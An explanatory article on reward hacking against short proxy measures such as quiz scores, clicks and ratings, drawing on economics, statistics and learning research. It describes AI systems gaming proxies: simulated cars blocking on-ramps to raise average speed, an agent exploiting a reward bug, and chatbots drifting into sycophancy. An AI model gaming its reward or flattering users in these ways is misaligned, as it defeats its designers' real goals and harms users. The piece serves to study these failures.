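# Reward hacking on short proxy measures: quiz scores, clicks and user ratings

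## What is a short proxy measure, and what counts as hacking it?

Reward hacking happens when a system raises the number its designers train or select it on through behaviour that does not serve, or even harms, the purpose behind that number. Researchers have mostly studied it in games, simulated robots and, lately, large language models. It also concerns tutoring programs that adapt to a student's answers, recommenders that pick the next video or article, and chatbots, all of which many people use every day.

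Designers of these products want outcomes that arrive late or that nobody ever measures, such as a student still knowing the material next term or a user getting a correct answer. A quiz score, a click or a thumbs-up arrives almost at once and costs next to nothing to collect, so designers train on these measures instead.

Reward hacking and closely related problems go by several names. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation, among others. It also lists reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its score. Most of the cases below don't involve tampering. The quiz scores, for example, are real results from students who answered the questions.

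### A tutor that crams

Suppose a school wants students to still know the material a month after a quiz, and it buys a tutoring program that decides when each student practises. The program can put all the practice on the evening before the quiz (cramming) or spread the same hours over two weeks (spaced practice). With invented numbers, students who cram average 90 on the quiz and 50 on a test a month later, while students who space their practice average 75 and 70.

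That later knowledge is the *target outcome*, the result the designers want. The quiz score is a *short proxy measure*, or *proxy*, a quick, narrow measurement that stands in for the target outcome. The program's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action in each situation, here which exercise to give to which student on which day. The *reward* is the number the program receives after it acts. An *optimiser* is any process that changes a system to raise a number. In reinforcement learning, the optimiser is an algorithm that tries actions, records the rewards and shifts the policy towards the actions that brought higher rewards.

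If quiz scores are that algorithm's only reward, it tries both schedules and settles on cramming, which scores 90 against 75 for spaced practice. The 20 points lost on the test a month later don't affect its choice, because that test isn't part of the reward. If the later test were the reward, the same algorithm would settle on spaced practice.

The switch to cramming is a *sign reversal*, a change that helps in the short run and harms in the long run, or the reverse. Many tutoring systems use *mastery* instead of a raw quiz score. Mastery is the system's estimate of how well a student knows a concept, based on the student's answers. If those answers all come soon after practice, cramming can inflate the estimate as well as the quiz score.

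### Early, narrow or careless

The next-day quiz is short because designers take the measurement early. Even an excellent quiz that covers every topic will miss whatever students forget in the following weeks. Designers can fix this by measuring later. When waiting is impractical, analysts sometimes build a *surrogate index*, which predicts the long-run outcome from several short-run measures.

Clicks have a different defect, which is that they capture very little of what anyone wants from an article or a video. A click shows that somebody opened the page, but not whether they finished it, learned anything or regretted the time it took. Clicks are one form of *engagement*, the observable use of a product, which also includes viewing time, replies and return visits.

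A measure can leave something out and still be safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A robot can clean any of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom, raising its reward never leaves the owner worse off, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. If it earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic (reward 1) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (reward 0), although those two rooms together are worth more to the owner. A click count leaves out much more of what matters than the two-room reward does.

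A thumbs-up is a short measure because the rater can give it with almost no thought. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would like to know how happy the user would be after looking closely at the result for a few hours. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training example, so the designers use quicker questions, such as "does the user seem happy when they see the office?"

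Chatbot users are in much the same position. Someone who asks about a tax rule and gets a fluent, wrong answer may well give it a thumbs-up, because checking would take an afternoon. Wang and colleagues argue that any simple score lumps unlike things together, so that a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn the same mark. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict the quick rating or reaction a person would give, then use the prediction as the reward. Such a reward can encourage *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests.

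Many measures are short in more than one of these respects, and each calls for a different fix. A three-hour exam on the morning after the lesson comes early, but it covers a lot and takes thought to mark. A yearly count of logins covers almost nothing even though it arrives late, so waiting longer would not improve it.

### What counts as hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy through behaviour that does not help the target outcome, or that harms it. The cramming tutor is an example because it gains 15 points on the quiz but loses 20 on the test. Many other disappointing results do not meet this definition.

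Random error is one of them, as when one student guesses three answers correctly and another has slept badly. These accidents raise and lower scores regardless of the policy, and they roughly cancel out over thousands of students. The 15 points from cramming remain, and a larger sample only makes the optimiser's estimate of them more precise.

A system can also do badly without hacking its measure. Suppose a poor tutor's students average 55 on the quiz and 50 a month later. They end up knowing no more than the students who crammed, but the school could tell from the quiz that they had learned little. Amodei and colleagues place reward hacking among the failures that come from a wrong objective, where maximising the objective does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They put harm from thin data or an underpowered model in a separate category. Better learning would help the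 poor tutor, but it would make the cramming tutor better at cramming.

A badly chosen goal is harder to distinguish from hacking. If the school cared only about quiz scores, cramming would be the right approach. If a video company wants viewing hours for their own sake and gets them, the system has done what its designers wanted. Critics may reasonably object to the goal, but the system is not exploiting a proxy, because the measure is itself the target. Outsiders often cannot tell what a company wants, so a researcher who alleges hacking has to state which target outcome the system is failing to achieve.

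Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turned these intuitions into a formal definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They saw two difficulties. First, a system trained on the exact opposite of the true goal would make the true result worse, but nobody would say it had hacked a proxy, because the measure was never a reasonable one. Second, optimisation might yield mediocre results instead of terrible ones, so a definition needs a threshold below which the result counts as hacking.

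One way to define both a proxy and hacking is by reference to a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving that exists before the optimisation starts. A measure is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In symbols, J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where R is the true reward, π the optimised policy, π_base the base policy, and J the average reward a policy earns over time, with later rewards discounted.

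One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The true goal is a low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised for speed alone, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

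The same definition applies to the tutor if we know how it taught before. Suppose the old version gave half its students a full course of spaced practice, and they scored 75 on the quiz and 70 on a test a month later. The other half got a thinner course and scored 60 and 55. Higher quiz scores went with higher test scores, so the quiz was a reasonable proxy, and the average on the later test was 62.5. An optimiser that is also allowed to use cramming lowers that average to 50, which counts as hacking. But if the old tutor's average had been 40, the same switch to cramming would count as an improvement, even though spaced practice would have raised the average to 70.

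Skalse and colleagues would call the quiz hackable at either school. They define a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and nearly every proxy does so once all possible policies count as candidates. Cramming and spaced practice are such a pair, whatever the school did before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues in its proofs and describes it as the less strict of the two. That definition suits real products, since a company usually has an earlier version to compare with, but it doesn't count a system as hacking if it replaces something bad with something mediocre. Anyone who says that a product hacks its measure therefore has to specify what the product is worse than.

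None of these definitions requires an intention to cheat. The cramming tutor has no representation of the later test, so it cannot decide to ignore that test. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent that comes across a programming error in its reward function and collects enormous scores from it. In training, this is as valid as any other strategy, because the score does not distinguish it from honest work. Some hacks by large language models do look strategic, and Wang and colleagues argue that such models can reason about how their evaluators work, but a tutor or recommender can hack its proxy without such reasoning.

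### Selection by A/B test

The optimiser can be a training algorithm or a company that shapes its product by experiment. In an *A/B test*, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. It then usually keeps the version with the better numbers and tests the next change against it.

Skalse and colleagues use "optimisation" for any search process that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards those with higher proxy reward. The search does not have to find the best policy, or even a locally best one. Their example is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, but a product team that ships one test winner after another is also optimising in this sense, even when nobody trains a model on the results.

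The tutor could reach the same result without a learning algorithm. Suppose every student starts on spaced practice and the product team tries small changes, first a reminder on the evening before the quiz, then a button for last-minute revision. If each winning change moves another tenth of the students from spaced practice to cramming, it raises the average quiz score by 1.5 points and lowers the average a month later by 2. After ten such changes the averages are 90 and 50, the same as with the learning algorithm. Nobody on the team decided that students should cram, and each change looked like a modest improvement.

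This kind of selection is slow because each test gives little more than a yes or no about one change, whereas training on ratings can draw on millions of separate judgements. But it also affects parts of a product that training doesn't, such as buttons and notifications, and it can lead a company to release a badly trained model. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, had looked good in A/B tests. To notice the 2-point losses, the tutoring company would need a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who don't receive a change for months or years, so that the company can measure its long-run effect.

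### Goodhart, Campbell and the cleaning robot

The worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity collapses when a government relies on it for control. Goodhart later called the remark a "jocular footnote" in *Whither Now?* (1997). In the early 1970s, the equations that predicted how much money people would hold had failed in most developed countries, almost always worst for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Most people now know Goodhart's law in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good one once somebody makes it a target. The popular phrasing comes from an article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

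In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, now known as Campbell's law, that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the test.

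Both accounts describe people changing what they do, bankers in one and contractors in the other. Amodei and colleagues applied the idea to machines in 2016. They wrote that a designer may choose an objective that seems to correlate closely with success at the task, but that the correlation breaks down under strong optimisation. For example, a cleaning robot that gets more done in an ordinary office also uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

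## Why can a measure that tracks the goal lead away from it?

The example of the robot that pours bleach down the drain shows that a correlation can break, but doesn't explain why. Measurement error is an obvious possible cause. Every quick measure contains some error, so an optimiser that pursues high scores will partly pursue the error. In the simplest case, this only makes the results disappointing, and something more is needed to make them harmful.

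### Noise disappoints but still helps

Suppose a company has thousands of recorded lessons and wants the ones that teach the most. A short trial gives each lesson a score equal to its true value plus a random error. Value and error are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

A lesson that scores 2 then has an expected value of 1. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any high score is luck. In general, the expected value is the score multiplied by Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)), which here is 2 × 1/2. A manager who takes the score at face value will be disappointed. Choosing by score still helps, though, because a random lesson is worth 0 on average, and a lesson that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. A much noisier trial, with an error variance of 4, would reduce the expected value of a lesson that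 scores 2 to 0.4, but no amount of such noise would make it negative.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out what happens when selection becomes extreme. If the company keeps only lessons that score above a high threshold m, their expected value is about m/2, so it keeps rising with the threshold. But the correlation between score and value among those lessons falls towards zero, as roughly 1.4/m. They call this case "benign". The top lessons as a group are far better than the rest, but someone comparing them with each other would find the score nearly useless and might conclude that the measure had failed.

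Value and error don't have to be independent for this to hold. With normal distributions, the expected value rises with the score whenever value and score start out positively correlated.

With other distributions of error, picking the highest score doesn't help. Suppose a logging fault gives one lesson in ten thousand a score of 1,000, regardless of its quality. The lesson with the highest score will then be one of the faulty ones, and on average no better than one picked at random. Statisticians call such an error heavy-tailed, because enormous values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form applies.

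Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form in which the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable items. In one version, the average item is worth 1, but items that score above 100 on the proxy are worth about 0.0001 on average. Clicks would have errors like these if the articles with the least content had the headlines that promised the most.

In all of these calculations, somebody picks among fixed items. A tutoring program or a recommender can also change its behavior, and it may be able to raise the score by giving up something the goal depends on.

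### Ten hours of study

The standard economic account of this problem is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which examines how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up developing students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

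Suppose a tutoring program has ten hours of a student's time to divide between drill on quiz questions and work on understanding. With invented numbers:

quiz score = 3 × hours of drill + 2 × hours of understanding

lasting knowledge = 2 × hours of understanding

Splitting the ten hours evenly gives a quiz score of 25 and lasting knowledge of 10. Spending all ten on drill raises the quiz score to 30 but cuts lasting knowledge to 0. Optimising only for the quiz score therefore leads to ten hours of drill.

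Yet the quiz might have looked like an excellent measure beforehand. Suppose three students all divide their time evenly but study for 4, 6 and 10 hours. They score 10, 15 and 25 on the quiz, and their lasting knowledge is 4, 6 and 10. Scores and knowledge correlate perfectly because the students differ only in how long they study, and longer study raises both. The program can't add hours, only change how they are split, and every hour it moves to drill adds 1 point to the quiz and takes away 2 units of knowledge. The old data couldn't have revealed this effect because every student split their time the same way.

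The damage depends on what each activity earns. If an hour of understanding added 3 points to the quiz and an hour of drill added 2, the same optimiser would put all ten hours into understanding, and the student would finish with a quiz score of 30 and lasting knowledge of 20. The quiz would still give credit for drill, which is worthless here, but it would do no harm. On the other hand, a small difference the wrong way is enough. If drill earned 2.1 points an hour instead of 3, the optimiser would still choose nothing but drill. (Real returns usually diminish, so real shifts tend to be less complete.)

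It also matters whether the two activities compete. In their model of the teacher, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus on the task that the employer can measure. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, it reduces to

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Let basic skills be worth 1 and higher-order thinking 2. If a unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking, the best bonus is 0. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is −1, which means a penalty for good test results. But if practice in basic skills makes thinking easier to teach, so that each unit brings another half unit along with it, the best bonus rises to 2. Both sides of the dispute over teachers' pay could therefore be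 right, about different subjects or different pupils.

Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze a case in which a homeowner can check whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful and gives good advice. A job done without care is worth nothing. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's attention to speed, so the best contract of the kind they consider pays a fixed sum and no bonus.

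That advice doesn't transfer easily to software. The fixed sum works because the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and has no preference about how to divide it. A reinforcement learning algorithm that receives the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the model to AI. In this version, a system spreads limited effort over several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, and 1 − λ describes how far the system has absorbed the designers' goal. A dimension with true importance w and reward weight r gets an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

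For example, suppose accuracy and pleasantness matter equally in a chatbot's answers, with w = 1 for each, but raters notice only pleasantness, which has a reward weight of 2. If λ is one half, the effective weights are 1.5 for pleasantness and 0.5 for accuracy. If quality grows with the square root of effort, a system with ten units of effort puts nine into pleasantness and one into accuracy. Its answers are worth √9 + √1 = 4, whereas an even split would make them worth about 4.47.

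Wang and Huang prove that under their assumptions the evaluated system always falls short of the best possible split of effort, and they call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than that phrase suggests, because it compares the system with an ideal, not with the company's previous system. An older chatbot with only four units of effort, divided perfectly, would give answers worth about 2.83. The lopsided new chatbot, at 4, is an improvement, and it doesn't count as reward hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Wang and Huang also accept that effort on one dimension can improve another, as when more careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. These spillovers reduce the loss.

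### More clicks, worse outcome

A measure can mislead even when nothing competes for time or effort. A change may raise the measure, and that increase may do real good, but the change may also do harm in another way that the measure doesn't capture. Medical statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, after their term for a stand-in outcome, a surrogate.

Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe a well-known case. Patients with ventricular arrhythmias, a disturbance of the heartbeat, were more likely to die of heart disease, so researchers treated arrhythmias as a surrogate for cardiac deaths. A new drug reduced arrhythmias and was approved, but later trials linked it to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

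Suppose a new notification brings each user 10 extra clicks a month, and each click leads to 1 unit of benefit for the user. The notification also interrupts meals and sleep, which does 15 units of harm. Clicks rise by 10, but the user is 5 units worse off (10 − 15 = −5).

Here the analyst was right about what a click is worth but wrong to assume that the change affects the long run only through clicks. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), a study of A/B tests at Netflix, sets out the conditions for predicting long-term effects from short-run outcomes. Together, those outcomes must "fully mediate" the long-term effects, and analysts must be able to work out how the short-run outcomes themselves affect the long run. The notification breaks the first condition. More data on the value of clicks would not reveal the problem, but some measure of lost sleep might.

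Optimising a notification for clicks can help or hurt the user, depending on how the harm grows. Suppose each click is worth 1 to the user and a more effective notification gets 20 clicks. The user ends up 5 better off if the interruption does a fixed 15 of harm, but 10 worse off if it does 1.5 of harm per click. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* draws the same distinction for medical treatments. Improvements in a surrogate can still predict longer survival when the risk of lethal toxicity is unrelated to the surrogate, but may not when the toxicity grows in step with the benefit.

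The second condition can fail even when there are no side effects. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen on a subscription streaming service. People with plenty of free time watch more, and they are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An estimate that doesn't account for free time will therefore exaggerate how much extra viewing helps to keep subscribers.

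In the extreme case, a change can raise the measure and harm the goal. Suppose a redesign leads 80 loyal subscribers, none of whom was going to leave, to watch one more hour each. It also leads 20 wavering subscribers to watch half an hour less each, and 4 of them cancel as a result. Total viewing rises by 70 hours, but the service loses 4 customers. The redesign affects cancellations only through viewing time, yet the total is misleading because it counts all hours equally, even though an hour has a large effect on whether a wavering subscriber stays and almost none on a loyal one. Long-running experiments are needed to find out how often real changes have this effect.

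### The bowl of chips

In the examples so far, a user's click or hour of viewing is at worst an incomplete sign of benefit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers people who choose things they don't, on reflection, want. In its opening example, a party guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping somebody would take it away.

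In the model, each user has two selves. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, based on a realistic expectation of what the impulsive self will do there. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants. They also assume that the platform aims only to improve its users' welfare, so any failure in the model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

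The *value* of content, v, is what the reflective self gets from an item on average while still interested. Its *span*, q, is the probability after each item that this interest continues. Its *moreishness*, p, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time spent on an item.

A session then has two phases. The user first watches 1/(1 − q) items on average with the reflective self's approval, and gains v − W from each. After that the user watches another p/(1 − p) items only because the impulsive self carries on, and loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives

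session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero. The platform can observe session length but not the benefit.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform make its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
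| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Every step up to the fourth row would look like a success in an A/B test. Sessions are longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of the app, and slightly beyond that point the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

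Suppose the platform leaves moreishness at 0 and finds content that stays interesting for longer, with a span of 0.9. Sessions again last 10 items, but the benefit is 10. We can't tell this platform from the one in the fourth row by session length alone.

Long sessions can be a bad sign even for people with no impulsive self. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Raghavan (2022) gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial video. One clear video solves the problem and the user leaves, while a series of confusing ones keeps the user watching much longer and helps less. In the model's terms, the confusing series has more span but less value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the most beneficial content, then it either is more moreish or has longer span and lower value.

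Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable per item, because the platform can then lengthen sessions only by offering content the user still wants on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to a bowl of salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

They also show that if moreishness never exceeds α and value always lies within β of some typical level v₀, the user's loss from maximising engagement is at most 2β × (length of the best session) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α). With α and β both at 0.1, v₀ = 2 and a best session of 10 items, the bound is about 2.2, and nearly all of it comes from differences in value. So even mild variation in quality can cause a large loss when sessions are long.

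A genre may suit one measure but not another. On a poster about the work, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the most-viewed calculus tutorial might be the best one, while clickbait can get many views and have little value. Taken with Raghavan's example, this means a platform could reasonably rank tutorials by views but go wrong by ranking them by minutes watched.

Moreish content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose value rises with moreishness, from 2 at p = 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1, with W and q as in the table. The user's benefit then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as sessions lengthen from 5 items to about 6. If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, sessions grow to 14.5 items and the benefit falls to 0. A team that checked early on would have found that longer sessions made users happier.

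Users can push back by using a service less often. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that keeps playing tracks automatically and profits from longer listening. If this person always starts a session, the algorithm has no incentive to switch to calm music. To steer it, the person's reflective side has to start fewer sessions and lose the benefit of those it skips.

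All of this is theory, and the model leaves out some things that matter, such as content that adapts during a session and habits formed by past use. Siding with the reflective self is also a choice. People sometimes feel guilty about an evening that did them good, and a platform that took every regret at face value would misread them too.

### Hackable is not the same as hacked

Since there are several ways for a good measure to go wrong, it is natural to ask whether any proxy is safe to maximise. Skalse and colleagues answer with a theorem about hackable proxies, those that rank some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In symbols, the set of candidate policies contains two, π and π′, such that

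J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average discounted reward, as before. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

The theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions at random with any probabilities. Over that set, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same reward, in which case there is nothing to optimise, or ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward, in which case it isn't much of a simplification.

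The three-room cleaning robot shows how randomness can make a safe proxy hackable. Rewarding the robot for just the attic and the bedroom was safe as long as it either cleaned a room or didn't. But suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and leaves the other rooms alone. On average, that policy earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

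The general proof works in much the same way. Mixing a very good policy with a very bad one in varying proportions gives policies of every quality in between. If the proxy and the true reward put some other policy at different places on that scale, some mixture will fall between those two places, and the proxy and the true reward will rank it and the other policy in opposite orders. Ignoring policies that do poorly on the proxy doesn't help, because the same result holds among those that come close to the maximum.

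The theorem is about whether a reversed pair exists, and it doesn't show that an optimiser will end up with the worse policy in that pair. In the robot example, a robot that maximises the two-room proxy cleans both the attic and the bedroom. The owner gets 2, more than from either policy in the reversed pair. At most, the robot tries the coin toss before it reaches that result.

Many reversed pairs are irrelevant for a similar reason. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a policy that solved climate change would have a high true reward and a low score for dishes, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find it. The definition also treats a loss too small for anyone to notice the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and suggest that later work could count only reversals above some threshold, or weight them by how likely an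 optimiser is to encounter them.

Real optimisers also choose from a limited set of options. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. For a company choosing among five versions of a tutor, such a proxy exists, but the company's quiz may not be one. The company could find out by following students on each version for long enough, but that check wouldn't cover any new versions it generated later.

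The outcome in practice therefore depends on which policies the optimiser can reach and in what order. Skalse and colleagues see a danger in simple behaviour that does a lot of good but scores low on the proxy. An optimiser may find it early, while the proxy and the true reward are both still rising, and the designers may come to trust the proxy just before the true reward starts to fall. This is one argument for stopping early or staying close to a policy people already trust. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand for a range of simulated tasks and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings.

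## Do high practice and quiz scores show that students have learned?

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether high scores during practice show learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews them and distinguishes performance from learning, which teachers often treat as the same thing. *Performance* is what anyone can observe and measure during or right after practice, and it is nearly everything a tutoring program records. *Learning* is a relatively permanent change in knowledge or skill that survives a period of disuse and carries over to new situations.

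People and animals can learn without performing any better. In a 1930 experiment, rats that found no food in a maze kept making errors for ten days. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors soon fell to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start, so they must have been learning the maze before the food appeared. The opposite case, in which performance improves but little learning follows, matters more for a tutor.

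### One session or two

Rohrer and Taylor (2006), in *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practise*, taught college students to solve one kind of mathematics problem and then gave each of them ten problems to practise on. Some students did all ten in one session (massed practice). Others did five, waited a week and did five more. Separate groups took the test one week and four weeks later, with these average scores:

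| Practice | Test after 1 week | Test after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten problems in one session | 75% | 32% |
| Five problems, then five more a week later | 70% | 64% |

Rohrer and Taylor reported no benefit from spacing after one week, so the 5-point difference at that point means little. After four weeks, students who had spaced their practice scored twice as high as those who had practiced in a single session. A program that compared the two schedules with a one-week test would have had no grounds for choosing spaced practice, and might well have picked the single session because it finishes sooner.

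In a second experiment, students did either three or nine problems in a single session. The second group did three times as well when measured by problems completed, but the six extra problems made almost no difference to later scores. These were 67% and 69% after a week, and 27% and 28% after four weeks.

In some experiments, the students who do better during practice do worse on a later test. In one that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, students learned to find the volumes of four differently shaped objects. Those who practised one shape at a time solved more problems during practice than those who got the shapes in mixed order, but did worse on a test a week later. A likely reason is that students who practise one shape at a time never have to work out which formula a problem needs.

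Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) combined 317 experiments and found that the best gap between practice sessions for retention is longer when the final test is further away. An optimiser that tunes a practice schedule on Friday quizzes will therefore tend to choose gaps that are too short for an exam in June. However, spacing helps less reliably with procedures than with facts, and some later experiments with mathematics problems have found no benefit.

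Asking students which practice conditions work best wouldn't necessarily help. Soderstrom and Bjork report that people often take their performance during practice as a reliable guide to long-term learning, and so come to prefer conditions that are worse for it. A tutoring company that chose its schedules by user ratings could easily end up with massed practice too.

### Practice with an AI

In these experiments, scores mislead mostly because the test comes too soon. A practice score can also mislead, even within the hour, if the student had help earning it.

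*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and the students worked through practice problems. They then took a closed-book exam, without laptops, on very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only the textbook and course notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

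The scores below for the two AI groups add the effects that Bastani and colleagues estimated to the textbook group's average.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

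Nobody trained GPT Base to raise practice scores, so the experiment isn't itself a case of reward hacking. But a company that ran it as an A/B test and looked only at practice scores would have chosen GPT Base over the textbook, even though GPT Base harmed learning. If it had compared all three, it would have chosen GPT Tutor, which did no harm, but it would have expected an enormous improvement in learning and got none.

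GPT Base also gave correct answers only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it each of 57 practice problems ten times. Its errors might have taught students bad methods, but it did not clearly lower exam scores more on problems where it made more errors of logic, and the evidence that its arithmetic errors mattered was weak. Bastani and colleagues think the main cause of the lower scores was that students used GPT Base as a crutch. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" If that explanation is right, a newer model that solves nearly every school problem would raise practice scores further without helping students on the exam.

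The students didn't notice the problem. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done significantly better on the exam.

Another trial that autumn strongly favoured an AI tutor. The Harvard physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller gave 194 students two lessons a week apart. Each student took one lesson in class and the other at home with a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT models. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and in the preliminary analysis they gained about twice as much from the AI. The class was a strong comparison because the course already used active learning, in which students work on problems together with an instructor's guidance.

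Both trials tested students almost immediately, so a difference in timing doesn't explain why their results disagree. The Turkish students took their exam at the end of the same 90-minute session in which they practiced. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that the Harvard students took tests at the start and end of each lesson. Neither result is therefore evidence about what students still knew a month later.

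The design of the tutors explains more. Kestin told the Harvard tutor to reveal only one step at a time and to encourage students to try a problem before it gave the answer, which makes it much more like GPT Tutor than GPT Base. The trials also tested different uses of AI. At Harvard the AI replaced a class and introduced new material, under supervision over Zoom, while in Turkey it helped students practise material a teacher had just reviewed with everyone.

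A later exam might have changed either result. In the experiments on practice schedules, students often gained in the long run from practice that felt harder at the time. GPT Base made practice easier, so a later exam seems more likely to show a wider deficit than a narrower one, but that is a guess. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* as part of a growing body of evidence that students use generative AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. It cautions that the paper doesn't settle how much harm this does.

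### Professors who raise this term's grades

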